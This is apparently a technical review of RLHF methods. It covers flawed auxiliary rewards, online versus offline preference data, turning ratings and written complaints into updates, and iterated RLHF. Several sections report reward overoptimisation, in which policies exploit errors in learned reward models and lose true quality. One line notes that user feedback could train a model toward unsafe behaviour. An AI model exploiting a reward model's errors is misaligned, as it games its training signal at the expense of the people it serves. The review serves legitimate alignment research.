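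The output of TPO is a final policy trained offline on every comparison.

Huang and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total shortfall in value of the policies used to collect data. Early on, the flawed models' policies are the better sources of responses, and the regret from using them grows at most like W√t, where W is the number of flawed models and t is the number of comparisons so far. In ordinary online learning, the bound depends on the complexity of the whole set of candidate policies, which is usually far larger than W.

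The late regime begins at around W²/Δ² comparisons, where W is the number of reward models and Δ is the shortfall of the best flawed model's policy. Ignoring constants, with four reward models and a best shortfall of 0.1, it begins after 1,600 comparisons. If the best shortfall is 0.05, it begins after 6,400, so a more accurate reward model stays useful for longer.

TPO stops relying on the flawed models because the policy for a given flawed reward model keeps the same shortfall however many comparisons people make. The policy trained on human comparisons keeps improving, and eventually even the cautious estimate of its value exceeds the others. From then on, that policy supplies the responses that people compare, which improves coverage further. If the flawed models turn out to be useless, the safeguard of reserving a fifth of the comparisons for ordinary learning keeps the late-stage bound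 to at most about five times what it would be without them.

### A test on news summaries

TPO as described needs too much computation for language models, so Huang and colleagues tested a simpler version that chooses policies by their win rate against the current one. They prove that a policy with a low win rate against a nearly optimal policy must cover the best policy poorly, which is a reason to discard it. A high win rate is less informative, because a policy can win by moving very far from the reference model and still have poor coverage. They acknowledge this gap between theory and practice but still favour policies with high win rates.

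The researchers trained T5-small, a model with 80 million parameters, to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. The feedback came from a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, which simulated a human annotator. They used four flawed sources of reward. Two were ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure a summary's similarity to one written by a person. The other two were larger T5 models, with 250 and 770 million parameters, which scored a summary by the probability they assigned to it.

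Each of the three rounds used 10,000 prompts. The current policy wrote 32 summaries per prompt, and the algorithm kept the four that its chosen flawed source scored highest, along with four ordinary samples. This best-of-32 selection stood in for training a separate policy on each flawed reward. The simulated annotator then scored all eight summaries, and the best and worst became a training pair. The simulated annotator also judged the final comparisons on 10,000 test articles. The table gives win rates after the third round, averaged over three runs, with 95% confidence margins. IPO and XPO are variants of DPO, and XPO adds a term that encourages exploration.

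| Method for updating the policy | Against the same method without flawed rewards | Against always using ROUGE, the worst source | Against always using the largest T5, the best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.0% ± 1.2 | 53.3% ± 1.5 | 50.6% ± 0.3 |
| IPO | 55.3% ± 1.1 | 51.8% ± 0.5 | 50.3% ± 0.5 |
| XPO | 52.2% ± 1.6 | 53.8% ± 2.9 | 49.2% ± 1.1 |

The flawed rewards gave a small, fairly consistent improvement over ordinary rounds. The algorithm also did about as well as it would have with the best source chosen in advance. In the DPO runs, it had switched back to ordinary online learning by the third round, as the theory predicts, because none of the flawed sources was still sufficiently better than the current policy.

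The experiment compared policies after the same number of prompts, so it measured the extra quality for a given amount of labelling, not how many labels the flawed rewards saved. The procedure would also be demanding for people, who would have to pick the best and worst of eight summaries for each of 30,000 prompts. ROUGE and BERTScore need a human-written summary of every training article, and they required little extra work only because the dataset already contained those summaries.

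### Why old comparisons are not enough

Two papers from 2024 explain why buying one large, varied set of comparisons and never collecting more falls short, even if coverage is what matters. Both compared offline training, which uses only a fixed dataset, with online training, in which the policy writes new responses as it learns. In both papers, a reward or preference model fitted to the same fixed comparisons scored the new responses, so online training had no additional human judgments.

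*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO needs stronger coverage than reinforcement learning against a reward model. DPO is guaranteed to find a good policy only if the reference model gives reasonable probability to every response that any policy might give. Reinforcement learning needs this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

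Song and colleagues' counterexample has three responses, and the reference model produces only the first two. DPO can fit comparisons between those two almost perfectly and still move probability to the third, because its loss covers only responses in the data. Reinforcement learning measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses, so it penalises the third response as soon as the policy produces it. This works only if the reward model's scores have a limit, since an unlimited score could outweigh any penalty. If scores stay between −2 and 2 and β is 0.5, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 8 nats under their bound.

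HyPO builds on this result by training with DPO on the old comparisons and adding a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled responses. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 judgments gave HyPO a win rate of 50.5%, against 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 nats instead of 69. New samples can therefore fix part of the weakness of offline training without new judgments. HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value function, but its win rate was still below the one PPO had achieved in earlier work.

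*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether coverage explains the gap in practice. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human raters, and most policies had 770 million parameters. On four datasets, online training did better than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best results were also higher.

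They then saved all the responses and labels from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy had exactly the same coverage as the online one, but with the IPO loss it did little better than ordinary offline training on most datasets, so coverage alone did not explain the gap. However, the shuffled data nearly closed the gap on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and also with a simpler loss that only imitates the preferred response. With larger policies, it came closer to closing it on two of three tasks.

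This result is hard to reconcile with the coverage theory, which assumes that training finds the best policy for whatever data it has, so the order of the data could not matter. But training takes many small steps from a starting point, and comparisons of responses the current policy would rarely write may not help it much. Tang and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they trained the starting model offline on pairs written by a finished online policy. These responses were much better than the original ones, but the trained model was only slightly better than the starting model. Training on data closer to what the starting model would write worked better.

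Huang and colleagues similarly found in their summarisation test that training on summaries written by the larger T5 models worked less well than using those models to choose among the small model's own summaries. They suspected the small model would have been very unlikely to write the larger models' text.

In a hybrid pipeline, then, good responses from the first stage are most useful for correcting the policy that wrote them and may do little for a fresh copy of the starting model. The samples can be slightly out of date, however. Tang and colleagues found that a small amount of shuffling did no harm, and that performance dropped only when they mixed data from widely separated points in training. This is encouraging for human feedback, which usually arrives in batches.

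### What fresh judgments add

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) draws the usual conclusion from results like these, that the coverage of a fixed dataset limits offline training and that actively collecting new data can overcome this limit. Other theoretical work estimates how much new feedback would help.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, analyse a procedure close to the two-stage pipeline. People first judge responses from the reference model, which gives a rough reward model and a policy trained on it. They then judge responses from that policy. To come within ε of the best value, the procedure needs a number of labels proportional to

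$$\max\left(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\; \frac{1}{\beta\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

where D is another measure of coverage. It describes how much larger a reward model's error could be on some unusual response than on the reference model's typical ones. The formula omits a factor for the number of possible reward functions.

Poor coverage adds a fixed amount to the number of samples needed here, whereas in earlier analyses it multiplied the total. If β is 0.5 and D² is 100, the coverage term is 400, however accurate the final policy has to be. At ε = 0.01 the accuracy term is 200, so coverage accounts for most of the samples. At ε = 0.001 the accuracy term rises to 2,000 and accounts for most of them instead.

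Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, extend the argument to many rounds of DPO in which each policy writes the responses for the next batch. If every batch is large enough, each round brings the policy closer to the best one. That improves coverage, so the following batch is more informative. To reach error ε, offline learning needs at least about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, where C is a coverage coefficient based on features of the responses. Repeated rounds need about

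$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where R limits how far the best policy can be from the starting model. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 comparisons offline and about 3,900 over repeated rounds. These figures show only how the formulas scale, because the constants they leave out are very large.

Even the first batch must contain at least about C comparisons, since it comes from the starting model. A flawed reward model could reduce this number by improving coverage before people label anything. Kim and colleagues do not analyse that case, but their argument implies this benefit when the reward model's errors are of the harmless kind. They also suggest using more of the labels in early rounds, when coverage is poor, and in the last round, when precision matters most.

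Old human comparisons can also reduce the need for new ones. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposes HPO, which trains on both. (HyPO has the same full name but collects no new judgments.) At each step, two policies write responses to a prompt, and a person compares the responses. The main policy then trains on all the new comparisons and a sample of the old ones, using DPO with an extra term that encourages exploration.

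In a simplified setting where reward depends on d features, HPO's error after T new comparisons is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\, d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}}$$

where d_hyb counts the directions in feature space that the old comparisons cover poorly. Both purely offline and purely online learning have worst-case errors of at least about √(d²/T). If the old data covers three-quarters of the directions well, HPO's formula gives the same error with a quarter of the new labels. The old data can be useful even if it contains none of the best policy's responses.

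The guarantee is weaker than this comparison suggests. HPO's bound includes a factor of R_max·e^(2R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward, and the other two bounds do not. At R_max = 1, this factor is about 7.4, which corresponds to 55 times as many labels. If the other constants are equal, the old data must cover more than 98% of the directions before the theory guarantees any saving.

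Bose and colleagues tested HPO only on an artificial problem with 500 possible responses, where a program generated the preferences. Starting from 500 old comparisons, HPO came closer to the best policy than purely online or offline methods did, even when the old comparisons counted towards its total number of comparisons. The old and new comparisons followed the same true reward, so the experiment supports reusing data with poor coverage but provides no evidence about reusing wrong labels.

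### Where the assumptions fail

Most of these theorems assume that the policy can represent the best policy exactly and that training finds the optimum for its data. Real networks may not meet either assumption, and the shuffling experiment gives a specific reason to doubt the second.

Huang and colleagues also assume that every candidate policy stays within a fixed probability ratio of the reference model. This holds if training solves the KL-penalised objective exactly and the reward has a limited range. An overoptimised policy may exceed this limit. Its value can also fall below the starting model's, in which case the theory gives no reason to prefer its responses. The benefit of the first stage therefore depends on stopping near the policy's peak value.

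The bound's large constants also make it weak at realistic settings. Kim and colleagues note that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. With β = 0.1 and a reward range of 1, κ is about 485 million. A policy whose value is only 0.01 below the best could then have a coverage coefficient of nearly 50 million without violating the bound.

Coverage of exact texts is even harder to use for long responses. If the best policy gives each of 200 tokens in an answer 5% more probability than the sampling policy does, the probability ratio for the whole answer is about 17,000. Yet a judgment of a nearly identical answer would probably teach the policy much the same thing. Coverage measures based on features account for this similarity, but the theorems that use them assume simpler models than real networks, often with features that are fixed and known in advance.

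The main difficulty with human feedback is that every proof here assumes one fixed true reward, which real annotators do not share, and random errors that average out. Systematic errors do not average out, however many labels people supply. Kim and colleagues point out that if the source of feedback is inexact, the policy converges to that source's preferences. With better coverage, the policy would then learn the annotators' mistakes from fewer labels.

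## How human feedback changes the model's weights

Human feedback can change the policy's weights in four ways. Developers can use comparisons between responses to retrain the reward model for another run of reinforcement learning, or to train the policy directly with DPO. They can also use a rating as the reward itself, or turn written feedback, such as complaints and corrections, into training targets. These methods differ in cost and in how much of the person's meaning they preserve.

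Suppose a user asks when the Titanic sank, and the policy writes four paragraphs that give the date as 14 April 1912. The ship hit the iceberg that night but sank early on 15 April. The user replies, "Too long, and the date is wrong." The two complaints should generalise differently. The policy should stop telling anyone that the ship sank on 14 April, but it should write shorter answers only to questions like this one. The user also doesn't give the correct date, so the policy has to get it from somewhere else.

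### Retraining the reward model

To use this complaint in a standard pipeline, developers need a comparison. An annotator sees the four paragraphs beside a two-sentence answer with the correct date and prefers the short one. Developers then train the reward model on this pair and many others.

The comparison records only which answer was preferred. The two answers also differ in tone and structure, so the reward model can learn which difference mattered only from other comparisons. Length is easier to learn than the date of one shipwreck because length varies in nearly every pair, while the date matters in hardly any.

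Other data can outweigh the complaint about length. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had a model write several responses to each of 2,000 prompts and measured how strongly the responses' length correlated with reward models' scores. The average correlation was 0.19 for the existing reward model UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for their own, so both tended to favour longer answers. A few objections to long answers would do little to change this tendency.

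The reward model then applies what it has learned, including any errors, to prompts nobody judged. If it has learned to score short answers higher on every prompt, the policy may cut a legal explanation to two sentences.

Rerunning PPO also takes a lot of memory, and getting the best results from it requires extensive tuning, which Dong and colleagues say is usually impractical with large language models. They chose DPO for their project for these reasons.

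### Repeated DPO

Repeated DPO trains the policy on new pairs of its own responses in each round. Dong and colleagues published a full recipe, with code and data, for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way. They ran three rounds, each with 20,000 new prompts.

1. The current policy, which in the first round is the starting model, writes 16 responses to each prompt. Half use a higher sampling temperature, which makes them more varied.
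2. A reward model scores every response. The best and worst become a training pair, unless they are identical.
3. DPO makes two passes over all the pairs collected so far, with β set to 0.1 and the starting model as the reference.

In the theory behind the recipe, one response comes from the best current policy and the other from a policy that explores where the data leaves the most uncertainty. Nobody can calculate that uncertainty exactly for a real network, so a practical substitute is to take the best and worst responses, which makes the two differ as much as possible.

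Dong and colleagues could not afford continuing human feedback, so they scored these responses with a reward model trained on public preference datasets, as a substitute for human annotators. They had also trained a model that compares two responses and predicts which is better. It was more accurate than the reward model on reasoning tasks (94.7% against 86.4%), but ranking 16 responses in pairs takes far more computation than scoring each one once.

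| | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 | 74.2 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 | 79.8 |
| Repeated DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 | 80.7 |

Repeated DPO did better than a single run on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and GSM8K. Language models judge the responses in the first three, and AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate against a strong reference model, adjusted for response length. GSM8K measures accuracy on school mathematics problems. Repeated DPO caused little or no loss on most other academic tests, although accuracy on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 62.3% to 60.8%.

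These scores depend heavily on the judge. The same model's AlpacaEval result rose from 31.3 to 37.2 when the judge configuration changed. Another version of the model reached 44.8 but did much worse on academic tests. Responses also became significantly longer than the starting model's, so the researchers tried subtracting a length penalty from each reward score.

Human annotators could not easily replace the simulated one, which scored 960,000 responses over three rounds. Even if they saw only two responses per prompt, they would have to make 60,000 comparisons. The two responses would also usually differ less than the best and worst of 16, so the policy would probably learn less from each comparison.

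For the Titanic question, DPO raises the probability of the short answer relative to the long one. The short answer contains the correct date, so the policy can learn it. But the loss uses the total log probability of each response, which gives every token the same weight. If the long answer has 300 tokens, the update penalizes each token in the accurate sentences about the iceberg as much as the wrong "14".

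### Ratings as rewards

The user could instead rate the long answer two out of five, and reinforcement learning can use that rating in place of a reward model's score.

Researchers used human feedback to train robots and agents in simple games before they applied it to language models. An early framework, TAMER, let a person train an agent by signalling approval or disapproval while it acted. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), TAMER codes each reaction as −1, 0 or 1, learns to predict the reaction to each action, and always takes the action with the highest prediction. It also has to match each reaction to the action that prompted it, because people respond after a short delay.

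TAMER assumes that people's judgment of an action doesn't depend on how well the agent is currently doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a target without crossing certain squares. Each worker watched the dog behave badly, acceptably or well for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the same acceptable but slow route. Workers rated the first step of this route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if acceptably and −10.8 if well.

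The same step therefore received positive feedback when it was an improvement and negative feedback when it was not. This matters for repeated rounds because raters may raise their standards as the policy improves. A score of two out of five in the first round might describe a worse answer than the same score in the fourth, so pooling ratings from different rounds is risky. Comparisons are less affected because an annotator judges both responses at the same time.

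MacGlashan and colleagues built their own algorithm, COACH, around this behaviour. It changes the policy's weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\,|\,s)$$

where α is the step size, f is the person's feedback, and π_θ(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. Positive feedback makes the action more likely next time, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning often uses an estimate of the advantage in place of f, meaning how much better the action was than the policy's average. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's reactions already resemble the advantage. If they match it, the rule converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

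One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only three of the five and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession. Later, a single reward for staying still made the robot move. The reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still. COACH avoids this because any positive feedback makes the rewarded action more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learned tasks in Minecraft from raw images.

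A later method, D3PO, trained image generators directly on human judgments. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) used it on a diffusion model in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*. Diffusion models start with random noise and remove it over a series of steps, and people can judge only the finished image. D3PO uses a variant of the DPO loss to apply that judgment to every step. If a person prefers one image, D3PO treats each of the 20 steps that produced it as better than the matching step for the other image. Updating one step at a time also saves memory, since standard DPO would have needed more than 100 gigabytes for the whole sequence.

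In one experiment with D3PO, people checked 1,000 images of hands in each of five rounds and marked the deformed ones. The share of normal hands rose markedly. In another, 16 people judged which of two images better matched a written prompt, for 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. Each round's model became the reference for the next. Five other people then evaluated images for 300 prompts and preferred D3PO's 55.7% of the time, against 18.7% for a method that used a reward model, 14.7% for the original model and 11% for fine-tuning on the preferred images alone.

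The assumption about steps is crude, since a preferred image can still contain a badly drawn hand. But Yang and colleagues had good reason to ask people directly, because no automatic method could reliably judge deformed hands at the time. Collecting 5,000 simple judgments may take less work than building a reward model from scratch for one narrow fault.

When a complaint has two parts, a rating loses more information than any of the other routes. A score of two out of five doesn't identify the length or the date as a problem, and it doesn't include a better answer, so the update can only make the four paragraphs less likely. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a redundant but correct answer and a compact one with many typos could both score 0.8.

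### Training on what people write

Written feedback identifies faults, but developers still have to turn it into something the policy can train on. The simplest way is to use a correction the person has already made. For example, in *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the model behind a Tencent code-suggestion product on the code users finally left in place, and the share of suggestions users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

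When users complain without correcting the answer, a model can write the correction. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. They call the approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). GPT-4o classified 26.5% of the users' messages as new attempts at the same request that included some feedback, and 1.3% as praise.

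For each complaint, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the original response using the user's message. The rewrite and the original became a DPO pair, with the rewrite preferred. Training also included a short summary of the user's tastes, which a language model wrote from the user's earlier conversations. For requests without follow-up, a second version of RLHI generated 64 responses and used a reward model to choose the best and worst based on that summary.

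The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 model, acting as a simulated user, preferred each model's responses to ChatGPT's original ones.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Best and worst of many, same reward for all users | 47.9% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Best and worst of many, reward based on the user's tastes | 51.3% |

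People also preferred the new models. Ten participants judged 50 responses each and chose the two RLHI versions over Llama without RLHI training 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. But most of the improvement in the simulated win rate did not depend on users' complaints. Training on rewrites that ignored the complaints raised the rate by 13.8 points, and using the complaints raised it by another 5.7.

The method also depended on a reward model to discard bad rewrites. The gain on this test was 23.4 points with quality filtering and 2.5 points without any. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues replaced its responses with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. A user may therefore complain about a fault that the new response does not have.

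Another experiment tested feedback on mathematics. Simulated users relied on existing human labels to point out which step of a solution was wrong, without giving the right answer. After training on 10,000 such solutions, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

In the Titanic case, a rewrite can shorten the answer and change the date without changing accurate sentences. The new date may still be wrong if the model hasn't learned the correct one. If the model replaces 14 April with 16 April, DPO will train the policy towards another wrong date unless the filter catches the error.

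#### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up message without generating a rewrite. The model calculates the probability of each token in its original response twice, once as usual and once with the user's later message added to the prompt. The difference gives each token a value:

$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i\,|\,x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i\,|\,x, y_{<i})$$

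Here y_i is the token, y_{<i} the tokens before it, x the conversation up to that response, and o the user's follow-up. Training makes tokens with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. The researchers call this self-distillation because the policy learns to behave as it would have if it had already seen the user's reaction.

Suppose the model gave "14" a probability of 60% without the feedback that the date was wrong, and 15% with it. The value of that token is log(0.15/0.60), or about −1.4. A word in the account of the iceberg that is equally likely with or without the feedback has a value of zero. The start of the second paragraph might also get a negative value, because the model would probably have stopped there if its input had included the user's preference for a short answer. The update can therefore treat the two complaints separately, which a comparison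 does not allow.

Training used about 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. The feedback came from real users, but they were reacting to responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 and Qwen3-4B from 37.9 to 46.1, while two versions of Olmo 3 7B gained only 0.9 and 1.4 points. Qwen3-4B also fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts, so the method seems to work less reliably when the model is worse at interpreting feedback.

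To check whether the gains came from imitating GPT-4, Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the responses in the same conversations, ignoring what users said next. Its AlpacaEval score dropped to 18.9, so imitation did not explain the gains. Qwen3-8B still improved to 50.7 with a random sample of conversations instead of the selected ones. This may be because unrelated replies have little effect on the weights. In the researchers' examples, when a user changed the subject, the token values were close to zero and the model hardly changed.

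The method can also adapt a model to one person quickly, at least in simulation. Another language model simulated a user who liked concise, casual answers, and judged the results. After 50 exchanges, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time. But Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a reasonable request from an attempt to train the model into unsafe behaviour.

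#### Putting the feedback in the prompt

Luo and colleagues place the feedback before the task and train the model to write the response that received that feedback. For response y, task x and feedback c, the loss is −log π(y | x, c). Given the Titanic question and the user's complaint, the model learns to write a long answer with the wrong date. When people use the model, the developers put praise such as "correct and clear" in the prompt instead, so the model writes the kind of response that usually receives such praise.

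In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to the starting model's probability times the chance that the response would earn the requested feedback. Suppose the starting model writes a bad answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and the bad answer earns praise 10% of the time and the good one 80%. The products are 0.09 and 0.08, so requesting a praised answer raises the share of good answers from 10% to 47%. In later rounds, the model writes responses with praise in the prompt, receives new feedback on them, and trains again.

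GPT-5-nano supplied all the feedback in the experiments, so the results apply to simulated critics. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after training on a fixed dataset, and to 38.7% after further rounds. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trained on numerical scores from the same critic, reached 38.4%. Written feedback did about as well as scores, but mathematics may be a poor test of its advantages because correctness matters much more there than style or tone.

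The method needed some information beyond the critic's words, because the researchers had to know the answers to choose one correct and one incorrect response to each problem for the first stage. They also had to remove feedback about length, such as "too long." When prompts asked for concise responses, the model wrote shorter ones, received approval, and trained on them, until training became unstable.

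In a smaller set of tests, feedback in the style of ordinary users led to 32.8% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for feedback in the style of a professional reviewer. However, GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds, and real users are less consistent than a model imitating them.

### Limiting each change to the right situations

None of these methods has an explicit way to decide how widely a lesson should apply. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called SLIFT. A language model first splits the user's message into separate points, then compares each with the original request and gives it one of three labels.

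- **Fix:** every fully satisfactory response to the request would have this property.
- **Spec:** some satisfactory responses would have it, but others would not.
- **Null:** the point is unclear, unrelated or in conflict with the request, so the model should not learn from it.

The wrong date is a Fix, since no good answer could contain it. The label for "too long" depends on the request. It is a Fix if the user asked for one sentence, but a Spec if the user only asked when the ship sank, since four paragraphs might suit someone else.

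SLIFT trains two small sets of extra weights on top of the same frozen model. The first, the Generalist, learns from the Fix points through a version of self-distillation. A second KL penalty keeps its behaviour close to the original model's wherever the feedback gives no reason to change. The other set, the Specialist, reads the request and the Generalist's answer and decides whether to keep the answer or suggest a change. It learns this from the Spec points but receives no user feedback when in use. If it suggests a change, the Generalist revises the answer once.

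Li and colleagues first tested SLIFT on MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user. The figures are average scores on new requests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Self-distillation on the whole message | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Training on 15,000 pieces of feedback from real users gave mixed results. Ministral's score rose from 65.9 to 69.7 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and from 63.8 to 66.4 on AlpacaEval 2. On new requests from the same source as the training data, its win rate, measured by a reward model, rose by only about one point.

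The Specialist needed training examples that showed when to leave an answer alone. Without them, Ministral's IFEval score fell to 57.6, well below its score before any training. The Specialist had probably begun to apply users' preferences to answers that already met their instructions.

The experiments also show that simulated feedback can be much more usable than the feedback people provide. A separate language model checked whether each message was relevant, specific and practical enough to learn from. It accepted 97.0% of the simulated messages but only 50.4% of the real ones. The gap barely changed after the researchers matched the types of task. In the real feedback, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the individual points as Fixes, so most of what users wrote gave no reason to change the model's default behaviour.

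### Costs and reuse

No experiment has compared all four routes with the same people, model and budget. The differences in cost follow mainly from how each route works.

| Route | Human effort | Computation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reward model | A few thousand comparisons can guide training on far more responses | Highest, with reward-model training followed by PPO | The policy exploits errors in the scores |
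| Repeated DPO | One comparison for each training pair | Moderate, with two networks and new samples each round | Responses grow longer, and good parts of rejected answers become less likely |
| Ratings as rewards | One rating for each response used in training | Low for each update | Ratings are noisy and standards shift |
| Written feedback | Little extra if users already give it, but much of it is unusable | From one extra pass over the response to many new samples | The model misreads a message or applies it too widely |

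A reward model's main advantage is that it can score new outputs without further human feedback. With 5,000 comparisons, DPO has at most 10,000 judged responses to train on. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons can score a million more, including responses to new prompts and from later policies. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes the same trade-off for image generators, where direct training avoids errors in a reward model but needs preference data for every update. Google DeepMind found that versions of its online method without a reward model were not competitive.

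That reuse has limits once the policy has moved far from the responses people judged. A direct update is safer when feedback is plentiful or concerns a single narrow fault, because it creates no separate scorer for the policy to exploit. Self-distillation on users' messages has the same advantage, provided the model understands the messages.

Many direct methods still rely on a reward model. The *RLHF Workflow* recipe used one to select every training pair, and RLHI used another to filter the rewrites. With this arrangement, people can identify faults in the current policy's responses while a reward model checks that the proposed corrections are improvements.

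Developers can also store the original feedback so that they can use it in more than one way. If they save the prompt, the responses, the person's choice and any comments, they can train the policy directly now and fit a reward model later. They can't recover the complaint about the date in the Titanic answer if they saved only its score of two out of five.

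## What to carry over from one round to the next

After a round, developers have a new batch of comparisons, a reward model fitted to them and a policy trained against that reward model. They can reuse each of these in the next round or replace it. These choices affect how much the policy improves in the next round, even when people supply the same number of comparisons.

### Three choices in every round

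*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, describes iterated RLHF as an algorithm in which developers make three choices in every round, after an annotator has compared the latest policy's responses.

1. The comparisons that train a new reward model, which always begins from the same initial weights. These can be the latest batch, all batches so far, or a sample from every batch that keeps the total constant.
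2. The score that PPO will maximise. It can come from the newest reward model, an ensemble of all the reward models so far, or one model whose weights are the average of theirs.
3. The point where the policy begins, which can be the starting model, the last policy or a point between two earlier sets of weights.

The in-between option for the policy is interpolation. If the last round began with weights θ_init and ended with weights θ_end, the new round begins with

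$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{end}}$$

Setting η = 1 is the same as continuing from the last policy, and a smaller η undoes part of the last round's training.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual form of iterated RLHF as adding each round's comparisons to all the earlier ones. Old comparisons can stay useful after the policy has changed. Suppose the first policy pads its answers, and annotators in the second round mark the padding down. The second policy stops padding, so the third round's comparisons contain no padded answers. A reward model trained only on that batch gets no evidence about padding, and the next policy may start padding again.

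### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested the options on small models. The policy was Pythia 410M, and the reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. To simulate an annotator, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from human feedback, to compare responses to 1,000 instructions per round. They ran PPO for 6,000 steps in each round with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001) and regularly scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions. Each method ran for four rounds with eight random seeds, except the set-up that used only the latest comparisons and restarted from the starting model, which had four seeds.

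In the first round, the policy's true score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies retrained from the starting model kept a positive score even at high KL divergence, whichever comparisons their reward models were trained on. Pooling all the comparisons worked best and was already ahead in the second round. Its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

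Most of that advantage probably came from the amount of data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. When the researchers kept the total at 1,000 but drew it from every round, the result was only slightly better than with the latest batch alone. Gao and colleagues' reward models had learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. If that rough threshold applies here, only the pooled model crossed it.

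Combining old reward models helped less. With 70 million parameters, neither averaging the scores of all the reward models nor averaging their weights into a single model clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. Each reward model had learned from a different policy's responses, whereas the members of ensembles in earlier work had all learned from the same comparisons. The older models were therefore probably less reliable on the current policy's responses. The differences were smaller with larger reward models. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to pooling by the fourth round.

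Starting each round from the original starting model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. An otherwise similar set-up that restarted each time kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy: long training had made the policy's responses less varied. A better reward model can then do little, because the policy rarely produces anything different for it to reward. Interpolation improved steadily on average, and more with the larger reward model, but it could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

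For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round. Every combination of choices still led to some overoptimisation after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues detected this by comparing the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with the simulated annotator's, since an average can hide large errors on a few responses. The two distributions drifted apart again at high KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first.

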